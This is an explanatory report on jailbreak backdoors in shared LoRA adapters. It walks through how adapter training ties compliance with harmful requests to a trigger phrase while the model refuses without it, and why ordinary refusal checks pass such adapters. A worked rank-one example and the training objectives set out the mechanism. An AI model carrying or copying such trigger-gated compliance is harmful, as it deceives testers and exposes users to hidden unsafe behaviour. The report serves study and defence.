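# Hidden jailbreak triggers in shared adapters for safety-aligned chat models

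## What a jailbreak backdoor in an adapter is

A jailbreak backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a chat model so that it complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model refuses them as usual. An adapter, which is a small file of added weights that changes how a model behaves, can contain such a backdoor, and people routinely download adapters from strangers.

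A jailbreak backdoor in an adapter targets a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse unsafe requests. Developers usually do this late in training, when people or another model mark outputs as safe or unsafe and further training rewards the safe ones. Companies such as Meta and Mistral then publish the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the weights can continue training it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, can undo refusals as easily as it can add a skill, because nothing in a published model prevents further training from changing them. In this report, "base model" means the chat model that receives an adapter, though other writers often use the term only for a model before any chat training.

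### The adapter

Most of a language model consists of large grids of numbers (matrices), each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry and leaves the owner with a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed something cheaper: freeze the original matrix and train only a correction to it, of a restricted form. In the notation of Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, a study of malicious adapters made for sharing, the new matrix is

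W′ = W + AB

where W is the frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, A is a thin matrix with d rows and r columns, and B is a flat one with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. (Hu and colleagues swap the two letters and multiply the product by a constant, which changes nothing here.)

If a layer's matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, a common width, and the rank is 16, then A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. The adapter therefore adds 131,072 numbers for this layer, or 0.8% of the roughly 16.8 million in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that the adapter adds the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, while the full matrix holds inputs times outputs. A complete adapter contains one such pair for every matrix its author chose to adapt. For GPT-3, which takes up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues got an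 adapter of about 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix.

The layer takes in a list x of 4,096 numbers and outputs Wx + A(Bx). B reduces the 4,096 numbers to 16, A expands those 16 back to 4,096, and the layer adds the result to Wx, its output without the adapter. The host can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another in moments, or compute W + AB once and store the sum, in which case the model runs exactly as fast as it did without the adapter.

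The correction AB acts on every prompt, harmless or harmful, with or without the trigger phrase. The backdoor is in the values of A and B, which have a large effect on the reply for some inputs and very little for others, so there is no line of code for a scanner to find.

### The trigger and the two rates

Security researchers have studied backdoors in image recognition and text classification for years, but only more recently in models that write free text. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for backdoors in text-generating models. Its triggers include a single invented word, a short phrase naming a topic, and a phrase that looks like a date. Some of the backdoored models respond to any one of several triggers, and others were trained on prompts that contained all the triggers at once. Some backdoors make the model insult the user, others make it refuse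 ordinary requests, and a jailbreak backdoor makes it comply with requests it should refuse.

Measuring it takes two numbers. Take n harmful requests, put each to the model as it stands, and count the replies in which the model goes along. That share is the attack success rate without the trigger. Then insert the trigger into the same requests and count again, for the attack success rate with the trigger. If J(y) is 1 when reply y counts as going along and 0 when it does not, and f(x) is the model's reply to request x, then

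rate without trigger = (1/n) Σ J(f(xᵢ))

rate with trigger = (1/n) Σ J(f(xᵢ plus trigger))

A working backdoor has a high second rate and a first rate close to that of the base model. One of the cleaner cases in the benchmark is Llama-2-13B-Chat with a one-word trigger, where Li and colleagues report 9.09% without the word and 90.91% with it. The untouched base model belongs in the comparison as well. It went along with 10.53% of requests without the word and 15.79% with it, so the word does little by itself. (Those two percentages are what 2 and 3 requests out of 19 would give, in which case the gap between them is a single reply.)

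Without that baseline, the rate with the trigger can be very misleading. The same attack on Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a similarly high rate of 89.80% with the trigger, but the original model already complied with 84.47% of the harmful requests, so the trigger had little refusal to remove. Without the trigger, the backdoored model complied with 57.92%, less often than the original.

### Deciding whether a reply counts

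Everything in those two rates hangs on J, and researchers compute it in two quite different ways.

The older method, which takes less computation, is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". If the reply contains none of them, the attack counts as successful. Liu and colleagues score their jailbreak backdoors this way and describe the method as the standard of the BackdoorLLM benchmark, so the percentages above are shares of replies without a refusal phrase. Details vary by study. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending models against the removal of refusals, checks the first 150 characters of a reply for 23 phrases.

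Many replies neither refuse nor help. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by phrase counting, the highest of the eight, but 2.7% when scored by a judge model, the lowest. The researchers read 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

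Phrase counting can also miss successful attacks, because a reply may apologise first and then answer in full. In the same study, a set of persuasive prompts against Vicuna had a success rate of 92% by phrase counting and 100% by the judge. So for at least four of the 50 requests, every reply contained a listed phrase, but the judge counted at least one of those replies as harmful help.

The alternative is to have a second language model read the request and the reply and rate the harm. The best-known rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

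score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The rubric gives a zero to refusals and to replies with nothing specific or convincing in them. To check it, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored replies 0.484 too high on average, compared with 0.012 for the rubric judge. Phrase matching also ranked the 17 jailbreak methods in an order that correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.394), so it is misleading as a guide to which attack to worry about.

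Both studies tested prompts that disguise or embellish a request. A backdoor prompt states the request plainly and adds a trigger phrase, so the translation failure does not carry over directly, and the error for backdoors may well be smaller. But phrase counting still errs if the trigger makes a small model produce incoherent text, because it counts that output as a successful jailbreak.

Judges can give a fluent set of instructions a high score for being convincing even when a step in the middle is wrong. Different judges' scores also conflict, and not in a consistent direction. For a method that wraps the request in nested fiction, Nguyen and colleagues got 0 successes out of 150 from a trained classifier and 56 from a judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions. For the translated requests, the same classifier found 94 and the judge 4. Without human labels for the individual replies,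 nobody can say which of the two was wrong.

A harm score near zero can mean that the model refused, or that it tried to help but wasn't capable enough. An adapter that removes a weak model's refusals might therefore look safe to a harm judge, even though the model no longer refuses. *INSEP* addresses this by asking separate yes-or-no questions (is the reply a refusal, is it coherent, does it directly attempt the request) and measures harm with a different classifier.

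The measured success rate also depends on the number of replies per request. If a model goes along with a given request 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 90 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, with no jailbreak and no backdoor. With one reply per request, there were no successes by either the phrase count or the judge. With 100 replies per request, every request had at least one success by the phrase count, and half did according to the judge. Rates with and without the trigger are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of tries and the same scorer.

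### Three adapters and one request

Suppose someone loads three different adapters into a chat model, one at a time. With each adapter, they ask the model to help write a phishing email, once in plain words and once with a secret phrase added.

| Adapter | Request alone | Request with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (trained on medical questions, say) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Uncensored fine-tune | Goes along | Goes along |
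| Backdoored | Refuses | Goes along |

The middle column is enough to identify the uncensored fine-tune, but not to distinguish the clean adapter from the backdoored one. Real adapters are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can also weaken refusals. A clean adapter may therefore comply with somewhat more harmful requests than the base model does, so a modest rise in compliance without the trigger is poor evidence of a backdoor.

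An uncensored fine-tune is a model or adapter whose maker has openly removed the refusals for every prompt. In the historical example, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish trained an adapter for the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, using one GPU and a budget under $200. On their own set of 783 harmful questions, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the adapted model refused 5. The adapted model also refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, an existing test set. Its scores on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed level or rose by a hundredth, so the adapter reduced refusals without seriously damaging the model's general abilities.

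Lermen and colleagues scored replies by phrase matching. For their own question set, a person also read every reply from the adapted model and added any refusals the phrases had missed, so the disappearance of refusals is about as reliable as such a finding can be. It is less clear how useful the replies would be to a criminal, since the paper shows selected samples and no harm scores. The researchers did not release the weights.

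Others have since made the procedure faster. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in one minute and from the 70B version in 30 minutes on a single GPU. It also notes that the result fits in an adapter of under 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. Researchers also use uncensored models in experiments. Souly and colleagues included Dolphin, which is based on a Mixtral model, because their other models produced too few genuinely harmful replies to test a scorer on.

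A backdoor's secret phrase is useful only when the people who chose the adapter, loaded it and typed the prompt are not all the same person. Someone who runs the model alone at home and wants harmful answers has no reason to use one, because they can make an uncensored model in minutes or download one with the word "uncensored" in its name.

### Who knows what

Strangers share adapters on a large scale, a practice that Liu and colleagues call share-and-play. They found more than 36,000 results for "LoRA" on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. On 8 May 2025, they counted 1,909 adapters there for Llama-2-7b-hf (1,836 of them LoRA adapters), 936 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (896), 850 for Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct (783) and 848 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (796), all popular models. Llama-2-7b-hf is not a chat model and has little refusal behavior to lose, so only the other three are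 relevant here. Common serving software lets a user swap adapters while the model is running, so trying a stranger's file takes almost no effort.

The adapter's author chose the base model, the trigger phrase and the training examples, and so knows everything about the backdoor. In the threat model of Liu and colleagues (the statement of what an attacker can and cannot do), the author needs only the public base model, an existing useful adapter to disguise the backdoor, and examples of the unwanted behaviour. The author cannot control who downloads the adapter or what anyone then types into the model.

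The model's host has the weights of both the base model and the adapter. The host can inspect them, run any prompt as many times as it wants, and usually has a description of what the adapter is meant to do well. It has not seen the adapter's training examples and does not know whether there is a trigger phrase or what it might be.

The third party is whoever types the prompt. On a home computer this is the host again. In a company's chat service it is a customer, who sees a text box and may not know that an adapter is loaded. The person typing may know the trigger phrase, because they wrote the adapter or learned the phrase from its author, or may use it by accident. Who is put at risk differs between those cases. Liu and colleagues assume accidental use, citing earlier work in which nearly any reasonable phrase could serve as a trigger, so an adapter's author could pick one that people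 are bound to use. But a tester is also more likely to stumble on a common phrase, while an odd one will hardly ever come up unless somebody has passed it on.

A jailbreak backdoor is also easier to miss than the other kinds when someone types the trigger phrase by accident. If they type it while asking for a soup recipe, they should get the recipe as usual, because the model would not have refused that request anyway. A backdoor that makes the model insult people is obvious the first time anyone types the phrase, whatever they ask.

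## How fine-tuning ties refusal to a phrase

A backdoored model has to give opposite replies to two prompts that may differ by a single word. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce this behaviour, and it needs only training examples with and without the trigger.

### An objective with two parts

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving the replies in the training examples. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the wanted reply. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.61 when it is 0.01.

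Li and colleagues write the objective for backdoor training in a form general enough to cover every target in their benchmark, from insults to jailbreaks:

θ* = arg min E[ L_clean(f(x_c), y_c) + λ · L_backdoor(f(x_b), y_b) ]

Here θ denotes the weights that training may change, which for an adapter are only the numbers in A and B. Each clean prompt x_c is paired with its normal reply y_c, and each prompt x_b containing the trigger is paired with the reply y_b that the attacker wants. E is the average over the examples, and λ sets how much the backdoor examples count relative to the clean ones.

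The formula does not specify what the clean examples contain. For their jailbreak backdoors, Li and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, paired with answers, and harmful requests without it, paired with refusals copied from the original safety responses.

A small calculation shows why the refusals have to be there. Suppose that a reply is either a refusal or compliance, and that each of three models is 99% sure of what it does. With λ = 1, their losses on harmful requests are:

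| Model | Request alone (refusal wanted) | Request with the phrase (compliance wanted) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
| Uncensored fine-tune | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.62 |
| Backdoored model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Training on both kinds of example therefore favours the backdoored model by a wide margin. If the refusals are removed, so that the clean examples are all recipes and homework questions, the uncensored and backdoored models have the same loss on harmful requests, 0.01. The uncensored behaviour is then easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to recognise the phrase. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) cites several earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers often produces a model that complies without any trigger, which makes the attack easy to notice. A training set full of refusals is therefore no evidence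 of good intentions, since someone building a backdoor needs them too.

Harmless requests that happen to contain the phrase need no training examples of their own, since there is no refusal to remove.

The weight λ matters most when the model has trouble recognising the phrase. If it cannot recognise the phrase at all, it must comply with the same probability p whether or not the phrase is present, and the total loss −ln(1 − p) − λ ln p is lowest at p = λ/(1 + λ). That gives 50% compliance for λ = 1 and 75% for λ = 3. A larger λ therefore makes the backdoor more dependable but also increases compliance when the phrase is absent, which a tester might notice.

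The backdoor examples also affect the model much more than the clean examples do at the start of training. The base model already refuses harmful requests, so the clean examples, which teach refusal, have almost nothing to correct, while the backdoor examples contradict what the model does. Early training should therefore weaken refusal in general, and the clean examples should begin to counteract this only once the model has started to refuse less often.

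### A worked example with one phrase

The following example uses invented numbers and a layer far smaller than any real one. The three numbers in its input x represent how harmful the request is, how strongly the phrase is present, and everything else about the prompt. The original matrix W leaves x unchanged. The first number of the output is the tendency to refuse, and the model refuses when it is above 2. The refusal direction is r = (1, 0, 0) and the trigger direction is t = (0, 1, 0).

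The attacker adds the matrix −c r tᵀ. This is an adapter of rank one: in the product AB, A is the column −c r and B is the row tᵀ. Applied to an input, it gives

(W − c r tᵀ)x = Wx − c(t·x)r

The dot product t·x multiplies the matching entries of t and x and adds them up, which here simply picks out the second number of x. So the layer subtracts c(t·x) from the tendency to refuse and changes nothing else. With c = 4:

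| Prompt | x | Refusal before | Subtracted | Refusal after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (5, 0, 3) | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmful request with the phrase | (5, 1, 3) | 5 | 4 | 1 | Complies |
| Soup recipe | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Soup recipe with the phrase | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 4 | −4 | Answers |

Without the phrase, t·x is zero and the adapter has no effect, no matter how many harmful requests a tester tries. The change is also small, since a rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the matrix. A rank-16 adapter has room for fifteen more changes of that size, which could hold a useful skill.

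The same example shows how training arrives at such a matrix. In this layer, a training step that makes refusal less likely for some prompt subtracts a multiple of r times that prompt's list of numbers. A step of size 0.1 on the harmful request with the phrase, x′ = (5, 1, 3), lowers refusal for that prompt by 0.1 × (25 + 1 + 9) = 3.5. It also lowers refusal for the plain request, x = (5, 0, 3), by 0.1 × (25 + 0 + 9) = 3.4. Both refusal scores end up below 2, so the model complies with or without the phrase.

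The matching refusal example pushes the other way, and if the two pushes are equally strong the total is

−0.1 r x′ᵀ + 0.1 r xᵀ = −0.1 r (x′ − x)ᵀ = −0.1 r tᵀ

The parts the two prompts share cancel, leaving only the phrase. Forty such pairs of steps give the matrix above, with c = 4. In real training, the pushes are unequal, and very unequal at first, so they never cancel exactly.

In a real network, unlike in the example, a phrase does not have a coordinate to itself. The network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and ordinary text will usually have a small component along t. A harmful request with t·x = 0.2 would lose 0.8 from its refusal score. One containing a near-synonym of the phrase, with t·x = 0.8, would lose 3.2. Its score would drop from 5 to 1.8, and the model would comply even though nobody trained it on that wording. This overlap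 helps testers because they don't need to guess the exact words.

The example also puts the request and the phrase into one list, whereas a language model keeps a separate list for each token (a word or piece of a word). The network therefore has to carry the information that the phrase has occurred from the phrase's position to the position where the reply begins. Attention layers do this in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models. The network has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, and later layers can amplify an early change or undo it. Only experiments can show which of the adapted matrices carry a backdoor.

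The same arithmetic applies to a trigger made of two phrases. If each phrase has a component of 0.5 along t, one phrase lowers the refusal score from 5 to 3 and both lower it to 1, so the model complies only when both are present. But one phrase would lower the score of a milder request from 3.5 to 1.5, and the model would comply without the second phrase.

### The refusal direction in a real model

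The example assumed that refusal has a direction, and there is evidence that something of the sort exists. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a fixed direction in the model's internal state characterises its readiness to refuse, and the further the state extends along that direction (its projection), the more likely the model is to refuse.

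To find the direction in Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes on, at the last token of each instruction. At every layer they then subtracted the average for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones:

r = mean(h for harmful instructions) − mean(h for harmless instructions)

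They used this direction to examine one of several backdoored models they had trained with adapters. They built 100 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair ended with the same harmful request and differed only in one earlier word, which was the trigger in one and an unrelated word in the other. At the model's final layer, the average projection onto the direction was 71.04 without the trigger and 67.89 with it. The projection was lower with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs.

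If the trigger made no difference, the probability of 95 or more pairs going the same way would be around 1 in 10²². The drop is also large relative to its variation between pairs, at 1.18 standard deviations.

It is harder to say how much this explains. The fall is about 4%, far from the 80% in the invented example, yet the backdoored versions of this model gave unsafe replies to 94–99% of harmful requests in the main tests when the trigger was present. These figures could be compatible if all hidden states share a large constant component along r, because a drop of 3 could then cover most of the distance between a request that the model refuses and one that it answers. Checking this would require the average projection for harmless requests, which Zhang and colleagues do not report for this test.

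They also do not report results for the same 100 pairs on the original model, without the backdoor. Swapping one word for another slightly changes any model's hidden state, so part of the drop might come from the meaning of the trigger word alone. The projection was also measured at the final layer, from which the model directly computes its next word, so the drop may reflect little more than the reply being about to begin with "Sure" instead of "I cannot". Measuring at an earlier layer would give better evidence about the cause. An even stronger test would be to restore the missing 3 points manually and check whether the refusals return.

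In one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, the trigger coincides with a small, very consistent drop in a quantity that tracks refusal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trigger uniformly suppresses the refusal signal, which is a broader claim than this measurement supports. A rank-one mechanism would produce such a drop, but so would other mechanisms.

### Learning to comply without harmful examples

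In the worked example, the adapter holds no harmful knowledge. It only lowers a refusal score, so whatever the model then writes must come from what it learned before. Li and colleagues trained their backdoors on harmful answers, and the backdoored model might have learned from those answers how to write such text. Their results therefore cannot show whether real models also rely only on what they learned before.

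In work from November 2025, Tan and colleagues removed the harmful answers from the training data. They fine-tuned two small open chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on mostly harmless instructions. The data also included a small number of harmful requests with a one-word trigger, each answered only with "Sure", and an equal number of other harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with the model's own refusal. The contrast is the same as before, but any content filter would pass this y_b.

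They then tested each Llama model on 100 new harmful requests that the original had refused, and took the median of three training runs. They measured the "Sure" rate, which is the share of replies that begin with that word. Separately, they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of replies that a judge model, GPT-4o, marked as unsafe.

With the trigger, the "Sure" rate climbed to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50. Attack success also rose steeply and levelled off beyond about 50 examples. In Llama-3.2-1B, it settled at around 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. The original model had refused every test request, so the backdoor also weakened refusals when the trigger was absent.

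The threshold number of poisoned examples was about the same for training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, although fifty poisoned examples are 5% of the smaller set and 0.5% of the larger. It was also similar for the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. Changing the trigger word hardly affected attack success.

So the models produced harmful text that had appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data. The likeliest explanation is that they had the relevant knowledge from their original training, and that fine-tuning changed only whether they would use it. A language model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it, and a reply that has begun with "Sure" is much more likely to continue with help than with a refusal. In rough terms,

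P(harmful reply | trigger) ≈ P("Sure" | trigger) × P(harmful continuation | "Sure")

For the Llama models at the plateau, the first factor was close to 1 and the second between 0.6 and 0.8.

For GPT-3.5-turbo the second factor was close to zero. Once the number of poisoned examples passed about 50, the model replied "Sure" almost every time and stopped. Tan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's heavier safety training had separated agreeing from helping. It is also possible that GPT-3.5-turbo faithfully copied its training examples, in which the reply ended after one word. The Llama models may have had a weaker signal to stop there, depending on how the training code treated the end of a reply. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

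Phrase counting would have given GPT-3.5-turbo an attack success rate near 100% for these one-word replies, and the judge gave it roughly zero.

Tan and colleagues also removed the harmful requests from the training data, leaving only harmless prompts, some of them with the trigger and the reply "Sure". The "Sure" rate still reached 100%, although this took about 150 poisoned examples. Attack success in Llama-3.2-1B was much lower than before, at roughly 20% with the trigger and 5% without. A habit of agreeing on cue therefore carries over to harmful requests, but only weakly. Most of the effect in the main experiment seems to depend on examples in which the trigger overrides a refusal.

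Some of the messier results fit the earlier account of training. With few poisoned examples, the "Sure" rate without the trigger varied widely between runs, and it fell to near zero only at 50 to 100 examples. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the same rate reached a shallow peak at around 50 examples and then fell rapidly. This is roughly what we would expect if a model first learns to agree in general and then learns to agree only when the phrase is present. The rate also varied more for a common trigger word than for rare ones, perhaps because a common word is less distinct from ordinary text. In the worked example, this would mean that t·x is seldom exactly zero.

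An adapter with a hidden trigger may contain no harmful content for an inspector to find. A filter that searched the training data for dangerous answers would pass every example in this study.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues describe their backdoor as compatible with adapters, but they did not compare adapter training with ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter can make only a restricted kind of change, which might make a backdoor harder to train. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility through a theoretical argument and experiments in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*

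Their theory concerns how much training on one example affects the model's output on another. They measure this effect with the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of the gradients for two inputs (the gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the weights). For a single layer under full fine-tuning, the effect between inputs x and x′ depends on x·x′. An adapter AB begins training with A at zero and B filled with small random numbers. At that point, the effect depends on (Bx)·(Bx′), where B has reduced each input to a few numbers.

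Suppose that in the worked example B starts as the row (0.5, 0.1, 0.5). It turns the plain harmful request into 4.0 and the one with the phrase into 4.1. An update to A that weakens refusal for one will weaken it almost equally for the other, so it is hard to weaken refusal only when the phrase is present. A backdoor depends on that separation, so by this argument a low rank should make one harder to train. Untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts random labels to make a model worse at everything, does more damage when training on bad examples also changes how the model handles good ones. Liang and colleagues therefore predicted that, compared with full fine-tuning, adapters would be more resistant to backdoors but less resistant to untargeted poisoning.

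The proof assumes an infinitely wide network in which the spillover stays fixed throughout training. In a real adapter, B changes too, and in the worked example further training would turn it towards t. Liang and colleagues found that, contrary to their prediction, the spread of the random starting values had very little effect on resistance to untargeted poisoning, and they give the changing weights as a possible reason.

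Most of the experiments used BERT-large, an older model that classifies text and does not chat, on six yes-or-no tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The backdoor made the classifier give a fixed answer whenever the trigger was present. Adapters resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning by up to 30% on two of the tasks and about equally well on another. Under untargeted poisoning, adapters lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the share of corrupted labels grew. As predicted, adapters with higher ranks held up better against corrupted labels but worse against backdoors.

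Adapters also kept higher accuracy than full fine-tuning under four other backdoor attacks, though the margin varied widely. Adapters scored 89.14% against 82.91% when the attack used several triggers, and 85.51% against 75.34% when the trigger was a writing style. The gap was much smaller for an attack that leaves the training labels correct (92.39% against 91.78%) and for one that hides the trigger in the task instruction (53.13% against 51.37%). The scores for the instruction attack are close to the 50% expected from random guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task, so that attack succeeded against both methods.

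Only one experiment dealt with jailbreak backdoors. Liang and colleagues trained three of them, modelled on those in BackdoorLLM, into Llama-3.2-3B. They then measured the attack success rate with the trigger present, where a lower rate means more resistance.

| Trigger | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | 90.91% | 84.85% |
| Phrase that looks like a date | 92.93% | 88.89% |
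| Phrase naming a topic | 86.87% | 84.85% |

The adapter has a slightly lower success rate in all three tests. All six percentages fit a test set of 99 requests. If that was its size, the gaps are 6, 4 and 2 requests, and the three tests total 268 successes out of 297 for full fine-tuning and 256 for the adapter, a difference that could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues don't report rates without the trigger or for the untouched model, so it is also unclear how often the model refused before fine-tuning. They call it LLaMA-3.2-3B, without the "Instruct" that marks Meta's chat versions, so it may be the base model.

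These results give no reason to think that adapters are more vulnerable to backdoors than full fine-tuning. The evidence that they are less vulnerable is fairly good for text classifiers but limited for chat models. Liang and colleagues recommend keeping the rank as low as the task allows, which is sensible advice for someone who trains an adapter on data they don't fully trust. It doesn't protect someone who downloads a finished adapter from a stranger, because an attacker would have chosen the rank and the data, and could have tested how often the trigger worked and retrained the adapter if necessary before uploading it.

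## Refusal with and without the trigger, and why ordinary checks pass

The usual safety check for a downloaded adapter is to give the model a list of harmful requests and count how many it complies with. This measures the attack success rate only without the trigger, so a backdoored adapter passes if it leaves that rate roughly unchanged. In published experiments, how well backdoored adapters do this has depended on the base model and on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

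### Five triggers in four chat models

The BackdoorLLM benchmark has the widest set of measurements. Li and colleagues trained adapters for four open chat models from 2023 and 2024 on one part of AdvBench and tested them on another. Each model received five jailbreak backdoors separately. Three used one of the benchmark's single triggers each, a fourth responded to any of the three, and a fifth was trained on all three together. The table gives each original model's attack success rate, then the average over its five backdoored versions.

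| Base model | Original, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.05% | 33.95% | 84.24% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.53% | 10.34% | 89.83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.12% | 35.99% | 84.24% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.47% | 57.63% | 88.88% |

(Two of the averages that Li and colleagues print, 33.26% for Llama-2-7B without the trigger and 84.39% for Llama-3-8B with it, do not match the five results behind them. The table has the recalculated values.)

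The trigger works in all four models, but the backdoor is better hidden in some than in others. It looks almost completely hidden in Llama-2-13B, where the five backdoored versions comply with 9.09% to 12.12% of requests without the trigger, compared with 10.53% for the original model. It is only partly hidden in Llama-2-7B, where all five versions comply more often than the original, at 27.27% to 38.40%. Llama-3-8B's compliance rate without the trigger changes little, but the original already complies with a third of the requests.

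Mistral rarely refused requests before the backdoor training. The refusals in that training made it refuse more often when the trigger was absent, so a tester who compared the two versions without the trigger would conclude that the adapter had made the model safer.

The choice of trigger matters much less than the choice of model. Averaged over the four models, the rate with the trigger is between 84.8% and 88.9% for every design. The result for the phrase that looks like a date is surprising, because that phrase did badly at other tasks. When Li and colleagues used it to make Llama-2-7B insult the user, it succeeded only 5.08% of the time, compared with 82.83% as a jailbreak trigger. One possible reason is that the model would otherwise almost never write an insult, so the trigger has to bring about the whole reply. A jailbreak trigger only has to push the tendency to refuse below some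 threshold, and a phrase that the model recognises weakly may be enough.

### Small test sets

Li and colleagues say they set aside 120 requests for testing, but most of the published percentages do not fit that number. The rates for the original Llama-2 models fit 19 requests, with 4 successes for the 7B model and 2 for the 13B. Of the 20 rates for the backdoored Llama-2 models, 16 match a whole number of successes out of 99, and nine of the ten for backdoored Mistral fit a total of 47, 48 or 49. The original and backdoored models were apparently tested on different numbers of requests, and the paper does not explain why.

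The usual measure of chance error in a rate is its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of requests. For 4 successes out of 19, it is √(0.21 × 0.79/19), or about 9 percentage points. A true rate from about 9% to 43% could plausibly produce that result. For 2 out of 19, the plausible range is about 3% to 31%.

The trigger's effect is much larger than sampling error. In Llama-2-7B it raises compliance by 50 points, which is about eight standard errors if each rate comes from 99 requests. The figures for concealment are much less certain. The 13-point rise without the trigger in the same model is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it might be chance, and so might the close match in Llama-2-13B. If the original model's true rate were 3%, the backdoored versions would comply three times as often without the trigger, and a large enough test would expose them.

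A baseline of 21% is also suspiciously high for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which never complied in the single-reply test by Nguyen and colleagues. If Li and colleagues counted refusal phrases, as Liu and colleagues indicate, their list may have missed some of the ways Llama-2 refuses. Some of the "successes" without the trigger would then be refusals, in both the original and backdoored models.

Li and colleagues also tested three of the triggers on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model, with success rates of 81% to 100%. This shows that the attack works on a larger model. They don't report success rates without the trigger for either model, so the results don't show whether the attack stays hidden on them.

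### Training a backdoor to stay hidden

In the BackdoorLLM experiments, the model learned by copying fixed examples. *bi-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, September 2025) instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring rule rewards some of them. The model answered each harmful request with and without the trigger, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The reward was highest when the reply with the trigger was unsafe and the reply without it was safe, so concealment was an explicit training goal.

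The evaluation used five sets of harmful prompts that were not in the training data. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to between 5.3% and 29.0% of the prompts, depending on the set. The backdoored version gave unsafe replies to 0–7.9% without the trigger and 99.8–100% with it. On the StrongREJECT requests, the rate fell from 22.6% for the original model to 0.6% for the backdoored version without the trigger. Two other backdoored versions, each with a different trigger, gave unsafe replies to 0–2.9% of the prompts without it and 98.6–100% with it.

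For an attacker, these figures are far better than those in BackdoorLLM. But Ji and colleagues do not mention adapters and appear to have trained all of the model's weights. Their results show how well a jailbreak backdoor can hide in a 7-billion-parameter model, but not whether one in a low-rank adapter could hide equally well.

The scoring also favours the attack, because Llama Guard 3 supplied both the reward during training and the main test results. Ji and colleagues rescored the replies of their backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat with a second, unrelated classifier. It flagged 88.7–96.4% of replies as harmful with the trigger, down from about 99% with Llama Guard. Without the trigger it flagged 0.3–15.5%, and on two of the five test sets this was at least 7 percentage points higher than Llama Guard's rate. Some of those flags may be false alarms, because Ji and colleagues don't report the second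 classifier's score for the original model.

Even by Llama Guard's count, the backdoor was not fully hidden. Without the trigger, the backdoored Llama-2-7B complied with 12.1% of one set of misuse prompts, compared with 1.1% for the original model. On the other four sets, the two models were within 3 points of each other, so a tester who used only one of those sets would have seen nothing unusual.

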